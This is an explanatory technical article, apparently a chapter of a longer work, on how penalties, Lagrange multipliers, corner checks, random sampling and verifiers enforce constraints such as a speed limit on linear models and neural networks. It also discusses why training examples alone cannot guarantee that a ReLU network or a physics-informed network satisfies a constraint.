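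*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines a loss that doesn't depend on how the rule is worded. It applies to networks that output probabilities for yes-or-no statements. These outputs are treated as the probabilities of independent coin flips, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the flips satisfy the rule. Suppose a network outputs a probability of 0.9 that an obstacle is near and 0.2 that the vehicle should accelerate, and the rule forbids both at once. The flips satisfy the rule with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82, so the loss is about 0.20. For complicated rules, computing this probability can require heavy automated reasoning.

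Rules about time, such as "don't tip the cup until you are above the bowl", need longer, error-prone translations into a loss. Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, found that the code for an earlier system had no loss for "until", although the accompanying paper defined one. They wrote their own translation in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks proofs mechanically, and generated the training code from it. Their loss uses smoothed versions of maximum and minimum. They proved that, as the smoothing is removed, the loss tends to zero if and only if the given sequence satisfies the rule. The proof rules out errors in how the loss measures a violation, but training may still fail to bring the loss to zero.

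### What a finite weight leaves over

When the data pulled against the speed limit, a squared penalty of any finite weight left the vehicle controller slightly above it. A model with one parameter w shows why. Suppose the data favor w = 2 and the rule is w ≤ 1. With a squared penalty of weight c, the developer minimizes

(w − 2)² + c·max(0, w − 1)².

For w > 1, the derivative of the total is 2(w − 2) + 2c(w − 1), which is zero at w − 1 = 1/(1 + c). The squared penalty is flat at w = 1, but the error on the data is still falling there as w increases, so a small enough violation always lowers the total.

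If the weight c comes from virtual examples with a squared error, it equals the number of virtual examples per real one. Reducing the violation to 0.01 then takes 99 virtual examples for every real one. Raising c directly in the formula needs no extra examples, but it makes the objective steeper. With c = 99, plain gradient descent diverges if its step size exceeds 0.01. Without the penalty, the limit is 1.

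An absolute-value penalty, c·max(0, w − 1), has slope c all the way down to the boundary. For c below 2 the minimum is at w = 2 − c/2, and for c of 2 or more it is at w = 1. This threshold of 2 is the slope of the data error at the boundary, which a developer usually doesn't know before solving the problem. DL2 translates "≤" into an absolute-value penalty, while Abu-Mostafa's hint errors for bounds are squared. The choice between an absolute-value and a squared penalty therefore affects how well the model meets the constraint more than the choice between examples and a formula does.

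Many developers penalize the constrained quantity itself instead of its excess over the limit, and then it may be that no weight gives the correct solution. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimizing cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ 0.5. The solution is x = π/6. But cos(x) + c·sin(x) is smallest at π/2 if c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 if c is above 1, which gives the highest possible value of cos(x). Their criticism doesn't apply to penalties on the excess alone. With the penalty c·max(0, sin(x) − 0.5), any c above about 1.73 gives π/6.

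### Weights that adjust during training

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, is a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. After each step, the algorithm raises λ by a fraction of the amount by which the model exceeds the limit. If the model is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero.

For the one-parameter model, the objective becomes (w − 2)² + λ(w − 1), which is smallest at w = 2 − λ/2. When λ is 0, w is 2 and the excess, w − 1, is 1. Adding the full excess to λ at each step raises λ to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75, while w falls to 1.5, 1.25 and then 1.125. λ approaches 2, the threshold weight of the absolute-value penalty, and w approaches 1.

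Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with multipliers on a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried, spanning six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of 20 multiplier step sizes on the same grid did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

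The one-parameter example is well behaved because its objective is convex, or bowl-shaped. In the cosine example, λ rises while x is at π/2 and falls while x is at 0, so the algorithm keeps jumping between the two and never reaches π/6. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) reports similar oscillations in a neural network that predicted whether offenders would reoffend, with constraints limiting the influence of gender and race. After its accuracy had settled, the network still broke at least one constraint on 85 percent of the training iterations shown.

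An older remedy is to keep the models from many iterations and pick one at random for each prediction. In the cosine example, choosing 0 half the time and π/2 the other half gives an average sine of 0.5, which meets the limit. But each choice of π/2 gives a sine of 1, the largest possible, so this remedy doesn't work for a rule that must hold every time.

An augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. In the one-parameter model, the remaining violation is (2 − λ)/(2(1 + c)). When λ = 0, this equals 1/(1 + c), the same violation that the squared penalty leaves on its own. When λ = 2, it is zero for any c. The squared penalty damps the oscillations, and the multiplier removes the violation that the squared penalty would leave.

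### What constrained-learning theory proves

In 2020, Luiz Chamon and Alejandro Ribeiro extended the theory of learning from samples to problems with constraints. They call a problem PACC-learnable, for "probably approximately correct constrained", if an algorithm given enough data very probably returns a model that nearly satisfies every constraint and is nearly as accurate as the best model that satisfies them all. The constraints are limits on averages, such as "the average overshoot over a given distribution of inputs is at most 0.001".

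Early results were weaker because they left an error that more data could not remove. This error arises because the proofs treat a neural network as an approximation to a richer class of functions, in which the problem is convex. A larger network helps reduce the error. Elenter and colleagues showed that, under several assumptions, the constraint values of a network trained with the best multipliers approach those of the ideal solution as the network becomes able to approximate more functions.

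Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, removed the leftover error with an augmented Lagrangian. In their theorem, the average violation on new data is at most the gap between training and true averages, which shrinks as the sample grows. The theorem assumes smooth losses and conditions at the solution that are hard to check in advance. It also applies to the best solution of the training problem, which training may not find in practice. On the recidivism data, 1.5 percent of predictions still changed when they flipped the person's gender.

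Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, object that these conditions are restrictive and that the extra penalty weight is awkward to tune. They use ordinary multipliers instead, with kernel models that grow with the amount of data. Their analysis shows that feasibility is difficult without convexity because several models may be equally good at the best multipliers, as 0 and π/2 are in the cosine example. The multipliers then determine only a blend of those models' constraint values. They define a number that measures how far this blend can be from what a single best model achieves. If this number is zero, their algorithm learns the problem exactly, given a further assumption about how its solutions behave as data accumulate. Otherwise, a violation of up to that size may remain.

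A limit on the average overshoot restricts how often large violations occur. If the overshoot averages at most 0.001, it can reach 0.1 on at most 1 percent of inputs from the same distribution. To rule out violations altogether, a developer would have to set the limit to zero, but the assumptions fail there. Elenter and colleagues and Rahimi and colleagues both require that some model have an average overshoot below the limit, and an average overshoot can't be below zero. Boero and colleagues instead require the constraint to have a nonzero gradient at a solution that just meets the limit, but the average squared overshoot has zero gradient wherever it is zero.

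## Why can a few examples guarantee a constraint in a linear model?

A limit on an average still allows rare violations. In a linear model, a developer can rule out all violations by checking a few well-chosen inputs, because a straight line can't spike between two points.

Suppose the vehicle controller sets its speed to f(x) = wx + b and must keep to the limit of 0.3 for distances from 0 to 0.2. Every distance in that range is a weighted average of the two ends. For example, 0.12 = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.2. A linear function turns a weighted average of inputs into the same weighted average of outputs, so

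f(0.12) = 0.4·f(0) + 0.6·f(0.2).

If neither f(0) nor f(0.2) exceeds 0.3, no weighted average of them can either. The output at every distance between 0 and 0.2 is such an average, so a constraint on infinitely many distances is equivalent to two conditions on the parameters, b ≤ 0.3 and 0.2w + b ≤ 0.3. If the developer has examples at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, the three in the middle add nothing to the guarantee.

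### From two ends to many corners

With several inputs, the constraint region might be a box, with a range for each input, or any other bounded shape with flat sides. Every point x in such a shape is a weighted average of its corners c₁ to cₖ, with weights a₁ to aₖ that are never negative and add up to 1. Therefore

f(x) = a₁f(c₁) + … + aₖf(cₖ) ≤ the largest of f(c₁), …, f(cₖ).

If a linear model stays within an upper limit at every corner of the region, it stays within that limit everywhere inside. The same is true of a lower limit. A round region has no corners, but the developer can enclose it in a box and use the box's corners. This preserves the guarantee but makes the constraint stricter than necessary.

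The argument fails if the allowed set has a gap. Suppose the rule forbids speeds between 0.1 and 0.2 because the vehicle rattles in that range. A controller with f(0) = 0.05 and f(0.2) = 0.25 obeys the rule at both ends but breaks it in between.

The limit may vary with the input, though. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a more realistic rule might be f(x)² ≤ 0.45x, which allows a speed of 0.3 at distance 0.2 and requires a full stop at distance 0. When f is linear, f(x)² − 0.45x is convex, or bowl-shaped, so it is also highest at one end of the range. Checking 0 and 0.2 is therefore still enough.

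*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) shows that corners also suffice for a single artificial neuron, which applies one nonlinear step to a linear function, if the region is a box. As one input increases and the others stay fixed, the neuron's output only rises or only falls. One can therefore start from any violation and reach a corner by moving each input in turn to whichever end of its range doesn't shrink the violation.

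### Avoiding the list of corners

A box with d inputs has 2ᵈ corners, which is more than a billion for d = 30, but checking a trained linear model takes only one evaluation. Its output is highest at the corner where every input with a positive weight is at its maximum and every input with a negative weight is at its minimum. During training, however, the weights change, and the worst corner can change with them.

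Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik (2002), in *Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, avoid the list by describing the region through its sides, of which a box has only 2d. For the vehicle controller, the sides are x ≤ 0.2 and −x ≤ 0. Multiply x ≤ 0.2 by a number u and −x ≤ 0 by a number v, neither of them negative, and add the results:

(u − v)x ≤ 0.2u.

If u − v = w, the left side is wx, so the speed wx + b is at most 0.2u + b everywhere in the region. The constraint therefore holds if there are numbers u and v with

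u − v = w, 0.2u + b ≤ 0.3, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0.

For the controller f(x) = 0.5x + 0.15, u = 0.5 and v = 0 work, because 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.25. Conversely, Farkas's theorem, a classical result on linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable numbers exist whenever the constraint holds, provided the region isn't empty. The theorem is a form of linear-programming duality, which pairs a question about points in a region with a question about weights on the region's sides.

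A box with 30 inputs has 60 such numbers, linked by 30 equations and one inequality. All these conditions are linear, so a standard solver can look for the model's parameters and the extra numbers together.

Fung and colleagues built the conditions into a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes. A region with a class label then has the same effect as infinitely many training examples. For the task of predicting whether breast cancer would recur, they took the regions from rules that doctors use. One rule predicts recurrence if the cancer has reached five or more lymph nodes and the tumor measures at least 4 centimeters. That region has a single corner and extends without end, so besides being correct at the corner, the classifier must not move back toward "no recurrence" as the node count and tumor size grow. The conditions on the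 region's sides ensure this.

The two rules alone covered only 32 of the 110 patients and classified 22 of those correctly. A linear classifier that Fung and colleagues built from the rules, without any patient data, classified 66.4 percent of patients correctly, compared with 66.2 percent for a standard support vector machine trained on the data. Their other task was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede a gene. For this task, 14 rules became 64 regions. None of the rules matched any training example, yet adding them reduced the errors from 9 to 5 out of 106.

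These figures measure only accuracy, so the classifiers may still have broken the rules. Fung and colleagues first state a training problem in which the conditions must hold exactly, but there may be no straight boundary that satisfies every rule. They therefore add an error variable to each condition and penalize its size, which turns the rules into soft constraints. In their illustration with 200 artificial data points, the boundary cuts through one of the regions even though the penalty weight on the rules is 100 times the weight on the data. They suggest trimming that region to the part on the correct side. Trimming is reasonable for rough medical advice, but it would remove a safety constraint wherever the model breaks it.

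### Meeting the conditions exactly

The corner argument gives a guarantee only if the model obeys the constraint exactly at the corners. Even in a linear model, a squared penalty of finite weight doesn't achieve this when the line that best fits the data breaks the rule. Suppose the speed limit at distance 0.2 is 0.3, but the drivers in the training data go at speed 0.3 + 0.5x at distance x, with distances spaced evenly from 0 to 1. If the developer fits a line by minimizing the mean squared error plus 10 times the squared overshoot at distance 0.2, the controller's speed there is 0.305, which is still over the limit. If the developer instead requires f(0.2) ≤ 0.3, the best line is about 0.165 + 0.673x, and the limit holds throughout the region.

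With a linear model, the developer can discover the violation by evaluating the controller twice, and can then lower the target slightly. With the same penalty weight and a target of 0.29, the speed at distance 0.2 is 0.295, which is within the real limit of 0.3. A soft penalty can thus lead to a model with a guarantee, but the guarantee comes from checking the corners after training.

Developers usually apply penalties at the training inputs, not at the corners. *SaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2021) addresses the problem that such a penalty only reduces violations on the training set. Its algorithm, Satisfiability Descent, allows only models that obey the constraint at every step of training. It uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. Given the rule "for all x from 0 to 0.2, wx +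 b ≤ 0.3", such a solver can eliminate x and leave conditions on w and b alone.

The solver must satisfy the rule, which is a hard constraint. The training examples are soft constraints, for instance that a prediction lies within a set distance of the observed value, and the solver satisfies as many of these as it can. Solving for all the examples at once becomes too slow beyond a few dozen. SaDe therefore passes the solver a small batch at a time (five examples in the experiments) and restricts the search to a small box of parameter values. The box extends from the current parameters in a direction that should lower the loss. If the solver finds no solution there within five seconds, the algorithm searches in the opposite direction. At the end, it returns the model with the lowest loss that it has visited.

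Goyal and colleagues tried SaDe on three tasks in which some of the data break the rule, and compared it with linear models that learned the rule from a penalty term. They then used the solver to look for counterexamples near each training example, changing no input by more than a tenth of its range:

| Task | Rule | Data that break the rule | Examples with a counterexample nearby, penalty | The same, SaDe |
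|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre of 793 songs | A Beatles song is pop or rock | 60 | 8.9% | 0% |
| 614 loan applications | No credit history and an income below $5,000 means refusal | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Spending of 1,000 households | Total spending is at most the income, and going out at most 5 percent of it | 862 | 77.5% | 0% |

The semantic loss of Xu and colleagues did better than the ordinary penalty on the songs. With it, 2.4 percent of the songs had a counterexample nearby. On the loans, both penalties happened to produce models with no nearby counterexamples.

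The penalty on the households was proportional to the overshoot. Such a penalty can enforce a limit exactly, but here it applied only at the training inputs. By the corner argument, a linear model that obeyed the rule for every household in the data would also obey it for every weighted average of those households. The counterexamples must therefore come from households for which the model still broke the rule despite the penalty, or from inputs just outside the set of those averages.

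Goyal and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy. SaDe classified 80.8 percent of the songs correctly, compared with 82.9 percent with the penalty, and 78.0 percent of the loans, compared with 78.4 percent. Its error on spending was lower. The comparison uses only test examples that obey the rule, because the right answer for the others is unknown. Training took about twice as long on the loans, 6 times as long on the songs and 30 times as long on the households. By default, the guarantee holds only when each input is within its range in the training data, so it doesn't cover a household richer than any in that data.

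For the songs and loans, it worked just as well to train without the rule and replace each forbidden prediction with the best allowed class. Goyal and colleagues argue that this isn't possible for spending, because there are many ways to correct a budget that exceeds the income, and correcting for one rule may break another. But in their own example, you can satisfy both rules by reducing the going-out budget to 5 percent of income and then scaling all the expenses down until they fit. The solver was too slow or too weak for neural networks, but a later extension, DeepSaDe, applies the idea to them.

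When a region has few corners, developers don't need an SMT solver. Boetius and colleagues repaired 100 linear models from a database index, where each model predicts the position of an entry and must stay within a fixed error bound. The models have one input, so each rule gives two corner conditions. Minimizing the squared error under linear conditions is a quadratic program, a type of problem for which standard software finds the best solution whenever there is one. Boetius and colleagues compared this method with two others, Ouroboros and SpecRepair, that search for counterexamples and correct the model in turn (whether such a loop ever ends is a separate problem):

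| Method | Models within the bound of 100 | Models within the bound of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic program | 72% | 97% |

The percentages include models that were within the bound from the start. The quadratic program succeeds whenever success is possible, so no straight line can meet the tighter bound for the 28 models where it failed. Ouroboros, which adds counterexamples to the training data, is the closest method to training on virtual examples. It failed on 42 models that could have met the tighter bound, and repaired fewer than half of those that started outside it and could be fixed. SpecRepair failed on 14 models that could have met the bound.

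### Examples in random places

Developers often copy real examples and add random noise instead of placing examples at corners. For a model with one input, random placement works nearly as well. Among 100 random distances between 0 and 0.2, the largest is on average only about 0.002 below 0.2, and the smallest is about 0.002 above 0. A line that obeys the limit at all 100 distances can exceed it only in the small gap at one end of the range. Random examples are much less effective when the model has many inputs.

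*Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (Rajput, Feng and colleagues, 2019) analyzes linear classifiers for two classes that a straight boundary can separate. The constraint is that small changes to a training input must not change the answer. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training input, so a change smaller than the margin cannot alter the answer. A boundary that classifies all the data correctly may still touch a training input and have a margin of zero. The paper works out how many added examples are needed to rule out such boundaries, assuming the trained classifier gets every added example right.

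With d inputs, at least d + 1 added examples are necessary. Suppose the vehicle controller only chooses between "stop" and "go", and the data contain "stop" at distance 0.1 and "go" at 0.5. If the developer adds only "stop" at 0.25, the controller may still switch to "go" at 0.5, with a margin of zero. Adding "go" at 0.35 as well confines the switch to between 0.25 and 0.35, so the margin is at least 0.15.

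d + 1 examples are also enough if the developer chooses them well, and they can even force the largest possible margin. The developer places d examples of one class on the best boundary and one example of the other class between them. No other boundary then classifies them all correctly (an input on the boundary counts as correct for either class). But the developer must already know the best boundary to place the examples this way, which leaves little for training to find.

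Making small changes to real examples doesn't require this knowledge, but it can take many more examples. Rajput and colleagues construct data sets in which the developer must add at least one changed copy for every real input of a class. The inputs lie on a parabola, far enough apart that the tangent at each one doesn't touch any of the others or their copies. If one input has no copy, its tangent still separates the two classes, with a margin of zero.

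For random noise of a fixed length r, they prove that the worst boundary consistent with all the examples has a margin of at most

r × √((2 ln N + 2 ln(1/δ))/d)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the total number of noisy copies. The margin is small because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. Most of the noise shifts a copy along the boundary and very little of it shifts the copy toward the boundary. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784. By this formula, a developer who wants even odds of a margin of r/2 needs at least about 10⁴² copies, whereas 785 well-chosen examples would suffice for the largest possible margin.

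Longer noise greatly reduces the number of copies needed. If the noise is roughly √(d/ln d) times as long as the largest possible margin, then on the order of d² copies of each training example guarantee a fixed fraction of that margin. But if the noise is longer than a certain multiple of √d times the largest margin, copies of one class land among those of the other. Rajput and colleagues prove that, for a data set of two points, it is then very unlikely that any straight boundary fits all the examples. The developer therefore has to set the length of the noise based on a margin they usually don't know.

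These results extend to some nonlinear classifiers. Rajput and colleagues call a classifier "respectful" if, whenever a group of training inputs of one class fits in a ball of radius ε, the classifier assigns that class to every weighted average of the group. Linear classifiers are respectful for every ε, and the nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, is respectful for small ε.

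If a developer surrounds a training input with d + 1 copies within ε of it, a respectful classifier must give the same label to the whole shape between them. For some data sets, a positive margin requires about that many copies of every training input. Adding random noise gives respectful classifiers about the same margin as linear ones. Ordinary training doesn't enforce respectfulness in neural networks, so developers can't count on it. Rajput and colleagues cite evidence that deep networks often give the same answer along the straight line between two inputs of one class, but that isn't enough for a guarantee.

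### A guarantee from random samples

Random examples can still support a guarantee with a stated probability, even for some models that are not linear in their inputs. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, addressed engineering problems in which a design has to satisfy infinitely many constraints. In their method, now called the scenario approach, the engineer draws N of the constraints at random and finds the best design that satisfies all N of them exactly. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, give a simple rule for choosing N. If the problem is convex, the design has d adjustable parameters and

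N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

then with confidence 1 − β the design violates at most a share ε of all the constraints, weighted by how likely the engineer was to draw them.

Suppose the vehicle's speed is a polynomial in the distance with ten coefficients, so d = 10. The developer wants a violation rate of at most 1 percent and accepts a one-in-a-million risk of being wrong. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so N must be at least 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,800. The developer draws 4,800 random distances from [0, 0.2], requires a speed of at most 0.3 at each of them, and fits the driving data under these conditions. A sharper formula, also from Campi and colleagues, lowers the number of distances needed to about 3,300.

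The bound depends on the number of parameters, d, because at most d of the sampled constraints determine the best solution. Removing any of the others would leave the solution unchanged, so they act much like fresh tests that the model has passed. A developer would need about 1,400 fresh tests without a violation to support the same claim about a finished controller. Using the samples as constraints during training takes roughly three and a half times as many, but it also steers training toward a controller that passes.

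Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra samples. Cutting the risk that the guarantee fails from one in a million to one in a trillion adds only about 2,800. Campi and colleagues set this risk to one in ten billion when they designed a device to cancel noise in a system whose properties they knew only within certain ranges. With three adjustable quantities and ε = 0.01, they needed 5,206 samples. By contrast, lowering the violation rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent takes 100 times as many samples.

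The scenario approach requires the problem to be convex in the parameters, but the problem doesn't have to be linear in the input. Convexity here means that if two settings of the parameters satisfy the constraint at a fixed distance, every weighted average of them does too. The polynomial is convex in this sense because its speed at a fixed distance is a weighted sum of the coefficients. But the corner argument fails for the polynomial because it isn't linear in the distance. For example, 0.25 + 20x(0.2 − x) gives a speed of 0.25 at both ends of the region and 0.45 in the middle.

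A model can also be linear in the input without being convex in the parameters. A deep linear network chains several linear functions, as in f(x) = w₁w₂x. Its output is a straight line in x, so checking the corners is enough. To keep the speed at distance 0.2 within 0.3, the product w₁w₂ must not exceed 1.5. The settings (3, 0.1) and (0.1, 3) both have a product of 0.3, so they satisfy this. Their average, (1.55, 1.55), has a product of about 2.4, which gives a speed of 0.48 and breaks the limit. The sampling bound therefore doesn't apply to this network.

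| Model | Linear in the input, so corners suffice | Convex in the parameters, so the sampling bound applies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, wx + b | Yes | Yes |
| Polynomial in x | No | Yes |
| Deep linear network | Yes | No |
| Neural network with nonlinear steps | In general, no | In general, no |

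## Why does that guarantee fail for neural networks?

The corner argument works only if the model turns a weighted average of inputs into the same weighted average of outputs. A nonlinear neural network doesn't do this, and with just two artificial neurons it can satisfy a constraint at every corner but violate it between them.

A very common nonlinear step in neural networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the vehicle controller sets its speed to

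f(x) = 0.1 + 3·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 0.1).

At distances 0 and 0.2, the two corners of the region, the speed is 0.1. Halfway between them it is 0.4, which breaks the limit of 0.3. If training changes the last term to 6·ReLU(x − 0.15), the worst violation moves to distance 0.15.

According to Boetius and colleagues, their proofs for linear models don't carry over to networks because a network's worst violation can lie anywhere inside the region and may move when the parameters change. Unlike with a linear model, the developer therefore doesn't know in advance which inputs to check.

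### A spike that five examples miss

Suppose the developer requires a speed of at most 0.3 at distances 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The straight line 0.1 + x satisfies all five conditions, and by the corner argument it obeys the limit everywhere in between. Now add three ReLUs to the line:

40·ReLU(x − 0.10) − 80·ReLU(x − 0.125) + 40·ReLU(x − 0.15).

The first makes the speed climb steeply from distance 0.10. The second turns the climb into an equally steep descent at 0.125, and the third cancels the descent at 0.15. The sum is a spike of height 1 between 0.10 and 0.15 and zero everywhere else.

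| Distance | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, line only | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Speed, line and spike | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.225 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The two controllers agree at all five examples, but at distance 0.125 the second one commands a speed above the vehicle's maximum of 1. It breaks the limit from about 0.102 to 0.149, almost a quarter of the region. A penalty at the five examples is zero for both controllers. If the driving data also contain no distances between 0.10 and 0.15, the two have the same training loss, so the loss does not favor the safe one.

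A sixth example at 0.125 would expose this spike, but a narrower spike fits between 0.10 and 0.125. The same three ReLUs, with larger weights, can put a spike between any two neighboring examples. So if the network has three spare neurons and its weights can grow without limit, no finite set of examples can rule out every violation. The spike must be steeper when the examples are closer together, and fitting it between a thousand evenly spaced examples takes a slope of about 10,000.

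### Counting the corners of a network

A ReLU network is still piecewise linear. The spiked controller bends at 0.10, 0.125 and 0.15, so it has four straight pieces within the region. The corner argument applies to each piece separately, so checking the speed at 0, 0.10, 0.125, 0.15 and 0.20 is enough to determine whether the controller obeys the limit. The developer's five examples included four of these points. The remaining point depends on the network's parameters, so the developer can find it only after training.

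The problem with larger networks is the number of pieces. Each ReLU is either on (its input is positive) or off, and the network is linear as long as no ReLU switches. A network with n ReLUs therefore has at most 2ⁿ on-off patterns, each with its own linear function. Many of these patterns may be impossible. For example, only four of the eight patterns for the spike's three ReLUs occur, because a distance above 0.15 is also above 0.10. A network with one input and one layer of n ReLUs has at most n + 1 pieces.

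Stacking layers can make the number of linear pieces grow exponentially. The function 2·ReLU(z) − 4·ReLU(z − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as z goes from 0 to 1. If its output feeds into a second copy, the result rises and falls twice, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies use 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 pieces.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks of 300 ReLUs that tell an unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. Such a network has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They also report that checking whether a ReLU network satisfies even a simple constraint is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a violation is quick to confirm once found, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to confirm. No known method for NP-complete problems avoids exponential running time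 in the worst case.

A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logic puzzle with yes-or-no unknowns a, b, c and so on, and rules such as "a or not b". Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each unknown, where 1 means yes. Its output is the sum of two kinds of terms:

- For each rule, a term that is zero if the rule holds. For "a or not b" this is ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b)).
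- For each unknown, a term that is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, such as ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 0.5).

At a solution of the puzzle, the output is 0. If the puzzle has no solution, the output is at least 1 everywhere. In that case, rounding every input to 0 or 1 breaks at least one rule, so each of that rule's options had a value of at most 0.5 before rounding. If these values add up to s, the rule's term is at least 1 − s and the terms for its unknowns add up to s, so the total is at least 1. The constraint "the output is always at least 0.5" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast verifier for networks could quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution. This problem is called satisfiability, and it is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

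*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) finds and repairs flaws in the original proof of NP-completeness. It also shows that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases can only be zero, one negative value or one positive value.

These results concern the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that their aircraft networks satisfy several safety constraints, including that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Their method could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 neurons in one hidden layer. NP-completeness therefore doesn't prevent a developer from proving a constraint for a particular trained network, but the proof comes from the verifier, not from the training examples.

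### Networks that learn physical equations

The spike shows that a bad controller can have the same loss as a good one. *On the convergence of PINNs* (Doumèche, Biau and Boyer, 2023) proves a theorem of this kind for physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which learn from both measurements and a physical equation. The training loss includes the average squared violation of the equation at sampled points, so the equation serves as a hint and the sampled points as virtual examples.

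One of their cases is an object slowed by friction. If u(t) is its position at time t, the equation is m·u″ + γ·u′ = 0, where m is the mass, γ the strength of the friction, u′ the speed and u″ the acceleration. Suppose there are n noisy measurements of the position, at least two of them different, and every layer of the network has at least n − 1 neurons. Then however many times are sampled, and wherever they lie, some parameter settings bring the training loss as close to zero as one likes while the true error grows without limit. The true error is the training loss with the violation averaged over all times instead of only the sampled ones.

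The guarantee fails because the derivatives in these bad solutions can grow without limit between the sampled points. The object stands still around every sampled time, where its speed and acceleration are zero and the equation holds, and jumps in between to pass through the measurements. A jump of height h that takes time w has a slope of about h/w, so the squared slope alone adds about w × (h/w)² = h²/w to the true error. This grows without limit as the jump gets shorter, and the acceleration term grows even faster.

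Their other case is a warm wire whose ends stay at temperature zero. The real wire cools gradually, but the bad network matches the starting temperature and then predicts zero throughout the wire immediately afterwards, which satisfies the heat equation at every sampled point. According to Doumèche and colleagues, the same proof works for any equation that holds wherever the function is locally constant, including the standard equations for waves, electromagnetism and fluids. The theorem shows that the training loss permits such solutions, but not how often training ends at one.

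With the speed limit, even an exact average of the overshoot would barely show a narrow spike in the controller's speed, because the average shrinks as the spike narrows. In a PINN, by contrast, the true error grows as a jump narrows, so an exact average would reveal the fault.

### What ridge regularization restores

Ridge regularization adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. Doumèche and colleagues prove that the size of a network's parameters limits all its derivatives. The derivatives can therefore grow without bound only if the parameters do too, and the ridge term penalizes large parameters.

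In the spiked controller, each ReLU multiplies its input by one weight, a, and its output by another, c, so it contributes a slope of ac. Since a² + c² is at least 2ac for positive weights, the slopes of 40, 80 and 40 in the spike add at least 2 × (40 + 80 + 40) = 320 times λ to the loss. A spike half as wide adds twice as much. If the spike doesn't help the controller fit the data, removing it now lowers the loss.

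As the number of sampled points, N, grows, the true error of the trained PINN approaches the lowest value that a network of its size can reach, provided that training finds the minimum of the loss and λ shrinks toward zero slowly enough. For the heat equation and a network with two hidden layers, the theorem requires λ to shrink no faster than N^(−1/116). With a million points, λ can fall only to 0.89, and reaching 0.01 would take 10²³² points. When λ is near 0.89, the ridge term strongly favors small parameters over accurate predictions. Doumèche and colleagues say that a smaller λ may well be enough for a particular equation, and suggest tuning it by comparing the error on the sampled points with the error on fresh ones.

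The theorem also concerns an average, which can approach zero even when the largest violation does not. Doumèche and colleagues give the equation x·u′(x) = 0 for x between −1 and 1, with the condition u(1) = 1. The only smooth solution is u(x) = 1 everywhere. A network can instead compute u(x) = tanh(px), where tanh is a smooth step from −1 to 1 and p sets its steepness. As p grows, the average squared violation goes to zero and u(1) goes to 1, but the output approaches −1 for every negative x. The largest value of x·u′(x) stays at about 0.45, and its location, x ≈ 0.77/p, moves closer to zero.

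For linear equations, adding a second penalty on the size of the derivatives at the sampled points restores convergence to the true solution. This result holds only in the limit of ever more samples and ever larger networks, so a network trained on finitely many samples may still violate the equation somewhere. *Physics-informed machine learning* (Doumèche, 2025), a doctoral thesis, then recasts such problems as kernel methods, which predict with a weighted sum of fixed functions. Their output is therefore linear in the weights, as in the polynomial controller.

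### Why random samples don't rescue the argument

For that polynomial controller, the scenario approach could still give an upper bound on the violation rate, because the solution of a convex problem depends on at most as many samples as there are parameters. A trained network may depend on every sample, even if it has few parameters.

Suppose a controller has one adjustable parameter, the position of a spike that breaks the speed limit over a width of 0.02. Data from a fast driver pulls the spike toward distance 0.1. The developer has 14 examples of the limit, spaced 0.015 apart from 0 to 0.195. No gap between them is wide enough for the spike, so training pushes it out of the region. If any one example is removed, the spike fits into the gap. The solution therefore depends on all 14 examples, so none can serve as a fresh test, whereas in a convex problem with one parameter it could depend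 on at most one.

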